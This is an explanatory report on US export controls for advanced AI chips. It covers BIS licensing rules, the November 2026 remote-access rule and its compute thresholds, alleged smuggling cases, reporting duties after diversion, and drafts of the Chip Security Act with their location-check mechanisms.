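Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case. Previously, it presumed that it would refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It applies only to exports from the United States, so a reseller in Malaysia can't use it to send the same chips to China.

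The applicant must certify or supply the following:

- The number of chips already shipped to US customers, and evidence that exports to China and Macau won't exceed half of the computing power shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If US customers have received 100,000 chips of one model, the limit for that model is 50,000.
- Confirmation that US customers won't wait longer because of the export and that foundries won't divert capacity from them.
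- Confirmation that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no barred party will use them remotely.
- The recipient's know-your-customer procedures and physical security.
- A list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.
- Confirmation that a recipient renting out the chips won't transfer model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS authorisation, or give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on them.
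- The name of an independent US laboratory that will test samples from every shipment before export.

The exporter must send the laboratory's results to BIS before the chips leave. If BIS disqualifies the laboratory, the exporter must name a new one before it can use the case-by-case policy again. The rule does not expressly require anyone to report a theft, a diversion or a breach of these promises after the chips arrive.

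The duty to correct earlier statements fills part of the gap. If the exporter learns that a barred company is using the chips remotely, or that the recipient has rented them to a Chinese customer who was not on the list, a fact it gave BIS has changed, so it must notify the agency immediately. The same applies to the promise about model weights, so a chip exporter may, unusually, have to report what happened to somebody else's weights.

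It is less clear whether the exporter must report a theft, because it described the recipient's security but did not promise that it would prevent theft. In each case, the exporter can report a problem only after learning of it. Much of the information comes from the Chinese recipient, and the rule does not require the recipient to tell the exporter when something changes. BIS has said it will routinely check the certifications itself, so an exporter that relies only on the recipient's word could learn of a breach from BIS.

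### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that companies need a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia or move them through the country. For items not on Malaysia's control list, a company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse them.

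Both requirements apply before the goods move. A data centre that discovers chips are missing isn't planning an export, so it has nothing to report under either requirement, and smugglers are unlikely to give the required 30 days' notice. The requirements may be more useful after an export, when investigators who trace a shipment can check whether anyone obtained a permit or gave notice.

Malaysia may soon collect information from data centres too. In November 2026 its trade minister said they would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Regular reports on both would allow a rough check that the chips are still there. An eight-chip server of the H100 or H200 generation draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 15 missing servers would lower the peak demand of a 125-server cluster from about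 1,250 to 1,100 kilowatts. But a month of light use could lower it by as much, and a data centre could run other machines in place of the missing ones.

In April 2025 Singapore warned companies not to use the country to evade other countries' controls on chips. It had already charged three men with fraud after a US investigation into how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained Nvidia chips, according to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025). Because fraud depends on deception, a supplier whose customer lied to it can report as a victim, which it may find easier than telling BIS that its own export went wrong.

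### Fifteen missing servers

Suppose a US exporter sells 125 eight-chip servers (1,000 chips) to a reseller, which resells them to a Malaysian data centre. The exporter ships them in October 2026, before BIS begins to require licences for Malaysia, and names the data centre as the recipient in its export filing. In December an auditor working for the exporter finds only 110 servers. The other 15, with 120 chips, are missing, and nobody admits to knowing where they are.

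| Party | What it probably knows | What it must report to BIS | What it may keep to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter | The serial numbers, the reseller's paperwork and the audit result | Any change to facts it gave the US government, which may include the end user of the 15 servers | Its suspicions about who took them |
| Reseller | How many servers it received, where it sent them and who paid | Changes to any certification it gave BIS, directly or through the exporter | A loss, or its own past violation, if it made no such certification |
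| Freight forwarder | The number of crates, the delivery addresses and who signed for them | Usually nothing, unless it made a statement to BIS itself | A mismatch between its delivery papers and the order |
| Data centre | How many servers arrived, who entered the building and what left it | Changes to any certification it gave BIS, directly or through the exporter | An unexplained loss, if it made no such certification |
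| Auditor | That 15 servers are missing | Nothing | The result, apart from what it owes its client |

None of these parties may lie to BIS, hide material facts during an investigation or falsify export documents. The last column therefore covers only information that no one has requested.

Whether the exporter has a violation to disclose depends largely on where the servers went missing. If someone sent the 15 servers directly from the United States to China, the exporter may have unknowingly made an unlicensed export. It could still face a civil penalty, so it has a good reason to disclose the violation itself. If all 125 servers reached the data centre and someone removed 15 a month later, whoever moved them probably committed the violation. The exporter could then send BIS a tip, but it would have less to gain from doing so.

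The forwarder's delivery papers may show where the servers went missing. If they show that 125 crates arrived, suspicion falls on the data centre. If they show 110, it falls on the reseller or the forwarder. But the auditor may never see these papers, and the forwarder may never learn that there was an audit. The exporter should ask for the papers at once so that it can tell BIS where to look while the servers might still be in Malaysia.

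If a stranger asks the exporter to repair a server with one of the 15 missing serial numbers, the exporter should refuse until BIS gives permission, because it would probably be servicing a diverted item. It should also pause further sales to the reseller until it has an explanation. It may keep supporting the 110 servers that are still in place, unless the audit shows that the whole purchase was a sham.

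If the exporter had shipped the servers in December 2026, it would have needed a licence for Malaysia unless the recipient was a qualifying US-headquartered company. BIS could have written a reporting duty into that licence, such as requiring the data centre to report any missing server within 24 hours. The exporter would also have made more statements to BIS in its application, so it would have more to correct. A licence therefore makes a duty to report more likely, but whether the data centre itself must report the loss would depend on the licence's terms.

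### Who knew and who told in the smuggling cases

In the Supermicro case of March 2026, in which the company itself is not charged, the defendants allegedly knew where the real servers were, while the compliance staff saw only replicas and had nothing to report. If the allegations are true, a broader reporting duty might have made little difference unless it covered what the insiders knew. US courts can attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but a company deceived by its own staff would dispute that. Self-disclosure also requires the authorisation of senior management, which is a problem if a senior manager is the person under suspicion. Commerce officials were already checking the servers by December 2025, so the company may have lost its chance to earn credit for disclosing.

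In the Florida case of November 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against four people over alleged exports of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors alleged that the group used a Tampa property company as a front and that one defendant's Alabama electronics business supplied the chips. About 400 A100 chips allegedly reached China before law enforcement stopped two further shipments. If the allegations are true, the seller and the buyer both knew about the scheme and would have incriminated themselves by reporting it. An honest supplier further up the chain might have noticed a property company buying AI chips, the kind of mismatch BIS had described in its guidance six months earlier.

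The dispute over Megaspeed, Nvidia's customer in Singapore, is about what counts as knowing. US officials say the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. This suggests the government went to Nvidia first, though Nvidia may have raised concerns privately.

Jensen Huang replied that Nvidia stopped because inspections were blocked, and that it had no proof of smuggling. His reply does not settle the legal question, because knowledge under the EAR doesn't require proof. BIS would still have to show that Nvidia was aware of a high probability of diversion, and a blocked inspection could have many explanations. If Nvidia was aware of this, it had to stop servicing the affected chips as well as selling new ones. Otherwise, it could lawfully have continued. Either way, the EAR's general rules did not require Nvidia to tell BIS about the blocked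 inspections unless they changed something it had already told the agency.

Nvidia has also known about some restrictions before they were public. Quartz (2026) reported that, after BIS published its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-headquartered buyers, an Nvidia official told Reuters that nothing had changed for the company, because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the licence requirement by letter. A reseller without such a letter might have misread the rules in good faith. If Nvidia did not pass the information on, the reseller could have sold chips without a licence to a buyer that Nvidia knew was covered by the requirement.

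## Duties of data centres and their suppliers when computing power is rented abroad

Until November 2026, it was unclear whether anyone needed a licence when a Chinese company rented chips abroad that it could not lawfully buy. BIS answered most of the question with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, while the agency was still collecting comments.

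The rule requires chip suppliers and foreign data centres to find out who is using the computing power, and to apply for a licence if too much of it goes to certain companies. Suppliers have to send BIS only two kinds of filing, and data centres usually send nothing unless they want a licence.

### The licence threshold

A supplier needs a licence under the new section 744.24 of the EAR if it knows that its chips or servers are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to "covered companies". A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

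To find a chip's TPP, BIS takes the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies that by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758. A supplier therefore needs a licence if covered companies can use 758 H100s, which fill 95 eight-chip servers. The National Law Review (2026) worked out the figures for other hardware:

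| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is low. A group of 95 H100 servers draws less than 1 megawatt, while BIS's 2025 guidance recommended extra scrutiny at 10 megawatts. The Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence.

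The threshold depends on how much computing power covered companies can use, not on the size of the data centre. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold. The length of the rental also appears not to matter, so renting out 758 chips for a week would exceed the threshold, while renting out 700 for a year would not.

It is less clear how to count two unrelated Chinese tenants that rent 400 H100s each. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, which suggests adding the two together. The total would be about 12.7 million TPP, which puts the data centre over the threshold. Katten, another law firm, advises data centres to track the total for each customer group, and counted that way, neither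 tenant exceeds the threshold. Adding them together is safer until BIS settles the point.

US cloud companies get no exemption for their foreign data centres, according to WilmerHale.

### Linked sites and intermediaries

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so a host can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between them. Data centers are linked if they share resources, balance workloads or copy data between them so that they work as a single unit, and a digital link is enough. If a host gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Jakarta and 400 in Bangkok and runs them as one pool, the customer has access to 800 chips. A supplier shipping servers to Bangkok therefore also has to ask about the linked capacity in Jakarta.

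If the customer instead rents 400 chips from each of two hosts that share nothing, neither host exceeds the threshold, and neither is likely to know about the other. The customer still gets 800 chips, although using them for one training run would be harder. It is unclear how the rule applies if the customer's own software spreads a job across the two hosts.

Computing power can also count when a covered company doesn't rent it directly. According to Holland & Knight's summary of BIS's explanation, the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps to train models for a covered company, or provides models to one. Suppose a Singapore software firm rents 800 H100s to train a model for a bank in Shanghai. The rental contract names only the software firm, so the data centre has to ask about the customer's clients as well as its owners to find out that the computing power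 is for the bank.

The phrase "providing models" could be read broadly. If a firm trains a model on 800 rented chips and sells access to hundreds of clients worldwide, only one of them Chinese, it is unclear whether all 800 chips would count.

Whether a licence is needed depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but data centres must also check whether people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control the company. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. If Chinese investors own 30 percent of a Singapore company, for example, the data centre should find this out even though the company may not be covered. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include a party that controls a company without owning most of it. If so, the Singapore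 company could be covered if the 30 percent stake gives the investors control.

### When a tenant's owner changes after delivery

Suppose a Singapore start-up rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Japan. Nobody needs a licence when the servers arrive, because the start-up has no connection with a restricted country. In March 2027 a Chinese company buys the start-up. The servers stay in Japan and the same engineers still use them, but the data centre is now providing nearly 16 million TPP to a covered company.

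BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, so the data centre must get a licence to continue, even if it had no part in importing the chips. The original exporter doesn't need one for a shipment it has already delivered, unless it knew at the time that the takeover was coming.

The data centre could apply before the takeover or reduce the start-up's allocation below 758 chips. It can't count on a grace period, since BIS allows 90 days only for services that began before the rule.

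The start-up will know about the sale first, but the published summaries of the rule don't mention any duty on a tenant to tell its data centre. The data centre's own duty depends on whether it has "knowledge" as the EAR defines it. A newspaper report of the takeover might be enough to give it that knowledge, but an unpublicised change among the start-up's shareholders might not, at least until the data centre next checks.

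### Warnings to buyers and information from data centres

A supplier that ships covered chips without a licence must warn the recipient about later changes of use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the supplier must state that providing covered companies with computing power above the threshold requires a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain it. Katten says the warning must be in writing. According to the National Law Review, the supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) cites section 744.24(e) as the source of the duty.

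The same duty applies to companies that re-export chips or transfer them within a country. A server maker that sells to a reseller must warn the reseller, which must warn the data centre when it sells the servers on. But a data centre that only rents out computing power apparently doesn't have to warn its tenants. The start-up in Singapore could agree to the takeover without knowing that its rented chips were subject to the rule.

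An exporter that wants to show it lacked knowledge of a prohibited use must also obtain information about the data centre's customer checks. It must keep records of this information and give them to BIS on request, but it doesn't have to file them.

If a data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier has knowledge, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The presumption would also apply if the data centre withheld information because it had promised its tenants confidentiality, so it needs their permission to share the results of its checks.

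BIS has made this test stricter. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* explains that under the 2025 guidance, it was already a warning sign if a cloud company couldn't confirm that its users were not headquartered in China. BIS now presumes that the supplier has knowledge, and the supplier must rebut that presumption.

The supplier doesn't have to tell BIS that a data centre refused. It can cancel the sale, and the data centre can then approach another supplier that may not know about the refusal. BIS would learn about the first attempt only if the supplier applied for a licence or sent in a tip. A duty to report refusals would add little work, because the supplier already has to notice them.

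### Monthly reports and the five countries

In addition to the rule on data centres, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, whatever their use. It considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it says it may impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

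This part of the rule requires no licence if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must then send BIS a monthly report under section 743.10. One line in Katten's summary suggests that the recipient reports, but its fuller explanation assigns the duty to the exporter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise assigns it to the exporter, re-exporter or transferor.

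The report is due on the first business day of the month after the transaction, which can leave a supplier only one day to file. A supplier that shipped servers to a US cloud company's data centre in Malaysia on 30 November 2026 had to report by the next day, while one that shipped them on 1 December had until 4 January 2027. Since the exemption depends on these reports, missing the deadline could make an otherwise lawful shipment unlicensed.

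The reports must name any additional end users and give the product's exact export classification and stock code, but they don't have to list the data centre's tenants or how much computing power covered companies rent. Each report describes a transaction when it happens, so it would not show that a tenant changed owners six months later. BIS will be able to see where US companies are building up large clusters in these countries, but it will have to ask who is using them.

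### The United Arab Emirates

Law firms describe the rule's treatment of the United Arab Emirates differently. Holland & Knight says the rule newly requires a licence for chips going there, except in transactions that involve only preapproved entities. The Federal Register summary lists only the other five countries.

A&O Shearman explains in more detail that when BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, it went back to a shorter list of countries. BIS kept the United Arab Emirates on that list only to the extent that a separate July 2026 rule, on favourable treatment for the country, would require a licence. The two accounts are compatible if the July rule is the source of the exception for preapproved entities.

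A supplier should check the July rule before shipping to the United Arab Emirates, because a monthly report exempts a US-headquartered buyer only in the other five countries. If the supplier needs a licence, its chances are better than for Malaysia. According to A&O Shearman, BIS presumes that it will approve applications for the United Arab Emirates but considers those for the five countries case by case. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to data centres in all six countries.

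### Recommender systems

A supplier doesn't need a licence under section 744.24 if covered companies use the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users. For example, a Chinese online shop could rent 2,000 H100s abroad to decide which shoes to show each customer. The supplier must file a report with BIS that includes the customer, the aggregate TPP and the supplier's checks.

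The exclusion does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. If the shop also used the chips to write product descriptions, it would no longer qualify, and the data centre might not notice.

Katten also points out a contradiction in the rule. According to BIS's introductory explanation, data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, but the regulation itself excludes them. A company that relies on the exclusion should ask BIS to confirm it before the 90 days run out.

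### Who must do what

| Duty | Who has it | Who receives the licence application or information | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a licence for a shipment | A supplier that knows of a prohibited use, or that ships to one of the five countries without an exemption | BIS | Before shipping |
| Get a licence for a change of use | The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer | BIS | Before the new use begins |
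| Get a licence for an existing service above the threshold | The data centre | BIS | Within 90 days of 19 November 2026 |
| Keep records of customer checks | The supplier, using information from the data centre | BIS, if it asks | From before the shipment |
| Warn about later changes of use | Anyone who ships or transfers covered chips without a licence | The next recipient | For each such transaction |
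| File monthly reports | The supplier of a US-headquartered recipient in one of the five countries | BIS | First business day of the following month |
| Report use for recommender systems | The supplier relying on the exclusion | BIS | As a condition of the exclusion |

None of these duties requires a data centre to tell its supplier about a problem that it discovers later.

### Misuse discovered after delivery

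Suppose the data centre in Japan learns in June 2027 that another tenant, a local company, has been using 1,000 H100s since March to train models for a Chinese client. The data centre needs a licence to let that work continue, and if it knows that someone has broken the EAR, General Prohibition Ten restricts what it may do with the chips.

Neither the rule's official summary nor the law firms' accounts describe a duty to report the discovery. The data centre will have to tell BIS about the tenant if it applies for a licence, but if it stops the work and doesn't apply, BIS may never learn about the tenant. If the data centre ignored obvious signs in March, it may have broken the rule itself, which would give it a reason to make a voluntary self-disclosure.

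The server supplier is in a similar position if it learns of the misuse. It must get a licence before sending more servers for the same purpose. If it filed a report saying the servers were for a recommender system, it must also write to BIS to correct that statement when it learns that the tenant was training a chatbot. A supplier that shipped without a licence or a filing might have no earlier statement to correct.

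As a result, whether BIS learns of the misuse can depend on paperwork from long before the misuse began. BIS could fix this by requiring a data centre that discovers past use above the threshold to report it within a few days. The data centre already has to recognise such use to apply for a licence.

Section 744.24 doesn't cover every kind of misuse. For example, it doesn't require anyone to act if a tenant with no link to a restricted country uses 1,000 rented chips to break into hospitals' networks.

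### Shipments since 2023

BIS also says some of this computing power was already subject to a licence requirement. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. In its explanation of the new rule, BIS says this control "is not, and has never been" limited to cases in which such a company receives or directly uses the chips. It also applies if such a company buys the chips through someone else, or is the only or main remote user of the data centre, with more than half of its total computing power.

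Unlike the new threshold, this older control can depend on whether the renter is the data centre's main user. If a Chinese company rents 60 of a data centre's 100 H100s, it uses less than a million TPP but is the main user, so on BIS's reading the exporter needed a licence. If the company rents 800 of 10,000 H100s, it uses only 8 percent of the total, so the older control doesn't apply on that basis, but the new threshold does.

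The National Law Review criticises BIS's reading as retroactive because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing power. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had earlier advised companies that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". BIS could reply that this advice covered renting out chips, while the 2023 control covered exporting them. The distinction is reasonable, but an exporter could easily have missed it.

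The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the 2023 control to another section of the EAR, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Companies asked whether the older control still applied. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026, BIS said that it did, but did not mention companies that only rented the chips.

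BIS had warned US persons in an earlier policy statement that they might need permission to support AI training for companies headquartered in restricted countries. But an exporter would not have learned from that statement that a licence depended on who used more than half of a data centre.

BIS advises companies to disclose past breaches of the 2023 control but doesn't require it, and Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first. A supplier's disclosure would have to identify the data centre and the other parties. If BIS opened an inquiry as a result, the data centre might come forward too late to get credit for its own disclosure. Companies involved in a past shipment that may have breached the control therefore each have a reason to disclose before the others do.

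The reprieve for data centres in the 31 May guidance covers only operators that otherwise comply with the EAR. A data centre that rents most of its capacity to a Chinese company can't safely assume that it meets this condition.

The status of the AI Diffusion Rule was also uncertain for a time. BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule, but on 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this announcement was itself a rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). The announcement therefore could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules. The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

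### The 90-day deadline and BIS's legal authority

A data centre that was already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Counting from 19 November 2026, the deadline is 17 February 2027. The licence must be granted by then, so a data centre that applies in late January risks having to stop the service while it waits. A&O Shearman says data centres that miss the deadline could face future export restrictions.

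BIS didn't define "significant" for this purpose. Law firms generally assume it means more than 12,000,000 TPP, but a data centre providing 11 million can't be completely sure that amount isn't significant.

WilmerHale points out that BIS didn't say which existing prohibition these data centres would break by continuing without a licence. If a tenant changes its use of the chips, BIS can argue that an in-country transfer has taken place, but a Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s in 2025 and still uses them in the same way has made no such change.

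BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its best argument is that it is still regulating physical chips, because a supplier has to ship them before anyone can rent them. This argument is strongest for new shipments, where the supplier needs a licence because of what it knows about the chips' intended use. It is much weaker for chips already in place, because there BIS comes close to regulating the rental service itself, which it had previously said was outside the EAR.

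BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act makes its position harder to defend. The bill would give BIS authority over foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's DIGITIMES article *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. Critics can fairly ask why BIS wanted new authority if it already had enough. BIS could answer that it wanted Congress to remove any doubt. Supporting a bill also doesn't prove that existing law is insufficient.

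If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. A data centre has to decide whether to comply before the dispute is settled. It can apply for a licence without agreeing with BIS about the law, but if it ignores the deadline, it could lose future chip supplies.

According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale sees this unusual statement as a sign of a split between agencies. Such a split would not invalidate the rule, but it may make it harder to predict how strictly BIS will enforce it.

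### The 2024 proposal for US cloud providers

Section 744.24 doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under that section.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. A provider would also have had to report to the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign person was using its machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The report would have identified the customer and described the training run.

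The proposal would also have required US providers to make sure that their foreign resellers carried out the same identity checks. A reseller that learned of a reportable training run would have had to tell the US provider, which would then have told the department. This would have worked much like a flow-down clause and had the same weakness, because the provider might have nothing to report if the reseller stayed silent.

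The customer checks were based on a 2021 executive order, and the reports on training runs were based on another from October 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, removing the main basis for the training reports. The department had not yet issued a final rule, and the proposal had no legal force, so no provider had been required to file a report.

The 2024 proposal would have given the government information that the November 2026 rule doesn't collect. A US host would have had to report a training run that it discovered after the rental began, even if the customer came from a friendly country. But the duty would have depended on the host knowing what its customer was doing, and a customer that wanted to avoid a report could have said nothing about its model.

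## Proposed duties to report diverted chips

Since May 2025, members of Congress have been trying to require that BIS be told when an exported AI chip is diverted, which export law does not currently require. Their main proposal, the Chip Security Act, would also require a way to check where exported chips are. By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Its sponsors had rewritten the reporting duty, and their June 2026 draft left open whether anyone would have to report and, if so, who.

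### From licence holders to nobody in particular

The *Chip Security Act*, as Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025, would apply to any person who had received a licence "or other authorization" to export chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. That person would have to report promptly to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) after obtaining credible information that a chip was not at the location given in the application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to.

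Credible information is less than proof, so a company could not delay its report until it had traced a missing chip to China. An auditor's written finding would almost certainly count as credible, but an anonymous email might not. The bill defined neither "credible" nor "promptly", leaving both to the rules that BIS would have had to issue within 180 days of enactment.

It was also unclear who had an "authorization". The EAR's licence exceptions let companies ship some goods without applying for a licence. A company that uses an exception arguably has an authorisation, but it has filed no application to check the chip's location against.

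The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft, kept the licence holder's duty but gave BIS a year to introduce it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, an August draft for the previous year's defence bill, did the same.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a different text by 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The new reporting clause, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give Commerce a year to issue a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a chip's security mechanism failed to confirm that the chip had not been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". The rule would have to allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering would also require a report. The clause does not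 specify who must report.

Like the 48-hour rule for late packages of dangerous germs, the new trigger requires a report whenever a confirmation is missing, so nobody has to judge how credible the evidence is. Grunewald and Fist attributed a similar trigger to a May 2025 bill, but the bill Huizenga introduced that month does not contain one.

Huizenga's draft of 28 June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), made the duty optional. It changed the committee's wording that the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement to "may include", so Commerce could obey the law without ever requiring a report. The sponsors probably still expected some notifications, because the draft also directs Commerce to ask the public which categories of persons the rule should cover and how they should submit notifications.

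The June draft contains two hints about who might have to report. It allows time for "persons to verify or repair" the mechanism, which suggests that the duty could fall on whoever operates it. It also exempts foundries from the mechanism requirements unless they also design the chips, so the duty could instead fall on designers such as Nvidia. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a December 2026 Reuters story in The Standard, says chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. The June draft contains no such duty, so Reuters was either describing a later text or simplifying.

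| Version | Who must report | Trigger | Time allowed for a report | Rule due after enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of May 2025 | Anyone who has received a licence or other authorisation | Credible information of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | "Promptly" | 180 days |
| Draft of July 2025 | The same | The same | "Promptly" | One year |
| Committee text of March 2026 | Nobody named in the reporting clause | The mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern, or there is evidence of tampering | A reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism | One year |
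| Draft of 28 June 2026 | Left to Commerce | As in March 2026, if Commerce requires reports | As in March 2026 | One year |

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The sponsors attached the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill, because Congress passes one every year. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, cited several sources who said the chip bill would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's version of the defence bill. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate version already included it, though this may have meant only a draft. In October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) had compared the defence bill that the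 House passed with a Senate committee's text, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet voted on its version.

On 4 December the journalist Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. People familiar with the talks told her that the act had undergone "minimal changes". Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it.

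The negotiators had not yet published the final text. If they made few changes to the June draft, Commerce can still choose whether to create a reporting duty, but if they started from the committee's text, it must create one. To tell whether it will have to report, a company can first check the reporting clause for the word "may" and then look for any mention of who reports.

Either way, the duty would not begin for some time. If the president signed the June wording on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have until 18 July 2027 to recommend mechanisms to Congress, until 16 September to propose regulations and until 20 December to finish them. With the same signing date, the May 2025 timetable would have required the duty to take effect by 18 June 2027.

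### What a location check can show

The June draft accepts three kinds of security mechanism and lets Commerce approve others. The first is a periodic audit or stocktake at the approved site. The second is a periodic statement that every chip is accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries or another firm that Commerce trusts. The third is an electronic check, or "ping". Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions or companies.

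In a ping check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip is not in Hong Kong, about 2,500 kilometres away. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine near the server could answer for it.

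A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. The 2026 texts therefore refer to a failure to confirm, which covers both cases.

The non-working replicas in the Supermicro case could fool an auditor who only counts servers, but they could not respond to a ping. If auditors come every three months, a thief who removes servers the day after a visit also has almost three months before the next one. Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that periodic visits let smugglers prepare, and argues for random inspections. The allegation that serial-number stickers were moved before a Commerce check supports her point, although the June draft does not stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits.

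The choice of mechanism also affects who first learns of a diversion. With pings, whoever runs the server finds out first, and that could be Nvidia. With audits, the auditor and the company that hired it find out first. With periodic statements, the company that signs the statement finds out first and would have to admit the loss itself. Commerce could settle the open question of who must report by requiring whoever operates the mechanism to do so, but it would need an exception for statements, because the signatory has the most reason to hide a loss.

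### False alarms

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, all where they should be. In an average month, 1 percent of them fail to confirm their location because of a faulty network card, a botched software update or a power cut. The 1 percent rate is an assumption, but any real system will have some failures. BIS would receive 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 reports a month, or 120 a year, and none would involve a diverted chip.

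At the same rate, 100,000 legally held chips would produce 1,000 reports a month. If smugglers moved 100 of them and all 100 stopped responding, BIS would receive about 1,100 reports, and 9 percent of those would concern a real diversion. Its few export control officers in Asia would struggle to investigate them all.

Allowing time for repairs before a report is due reduces the number of reports. If technicians fix nine faults in ten within a week, a one-week wait cuts the ten monthly reports to one. But the wait also gives smugglers a week to move chips before a report is due. A month-long wait could use up most of the time available to stop a shipment like the one in the Malaysian case.

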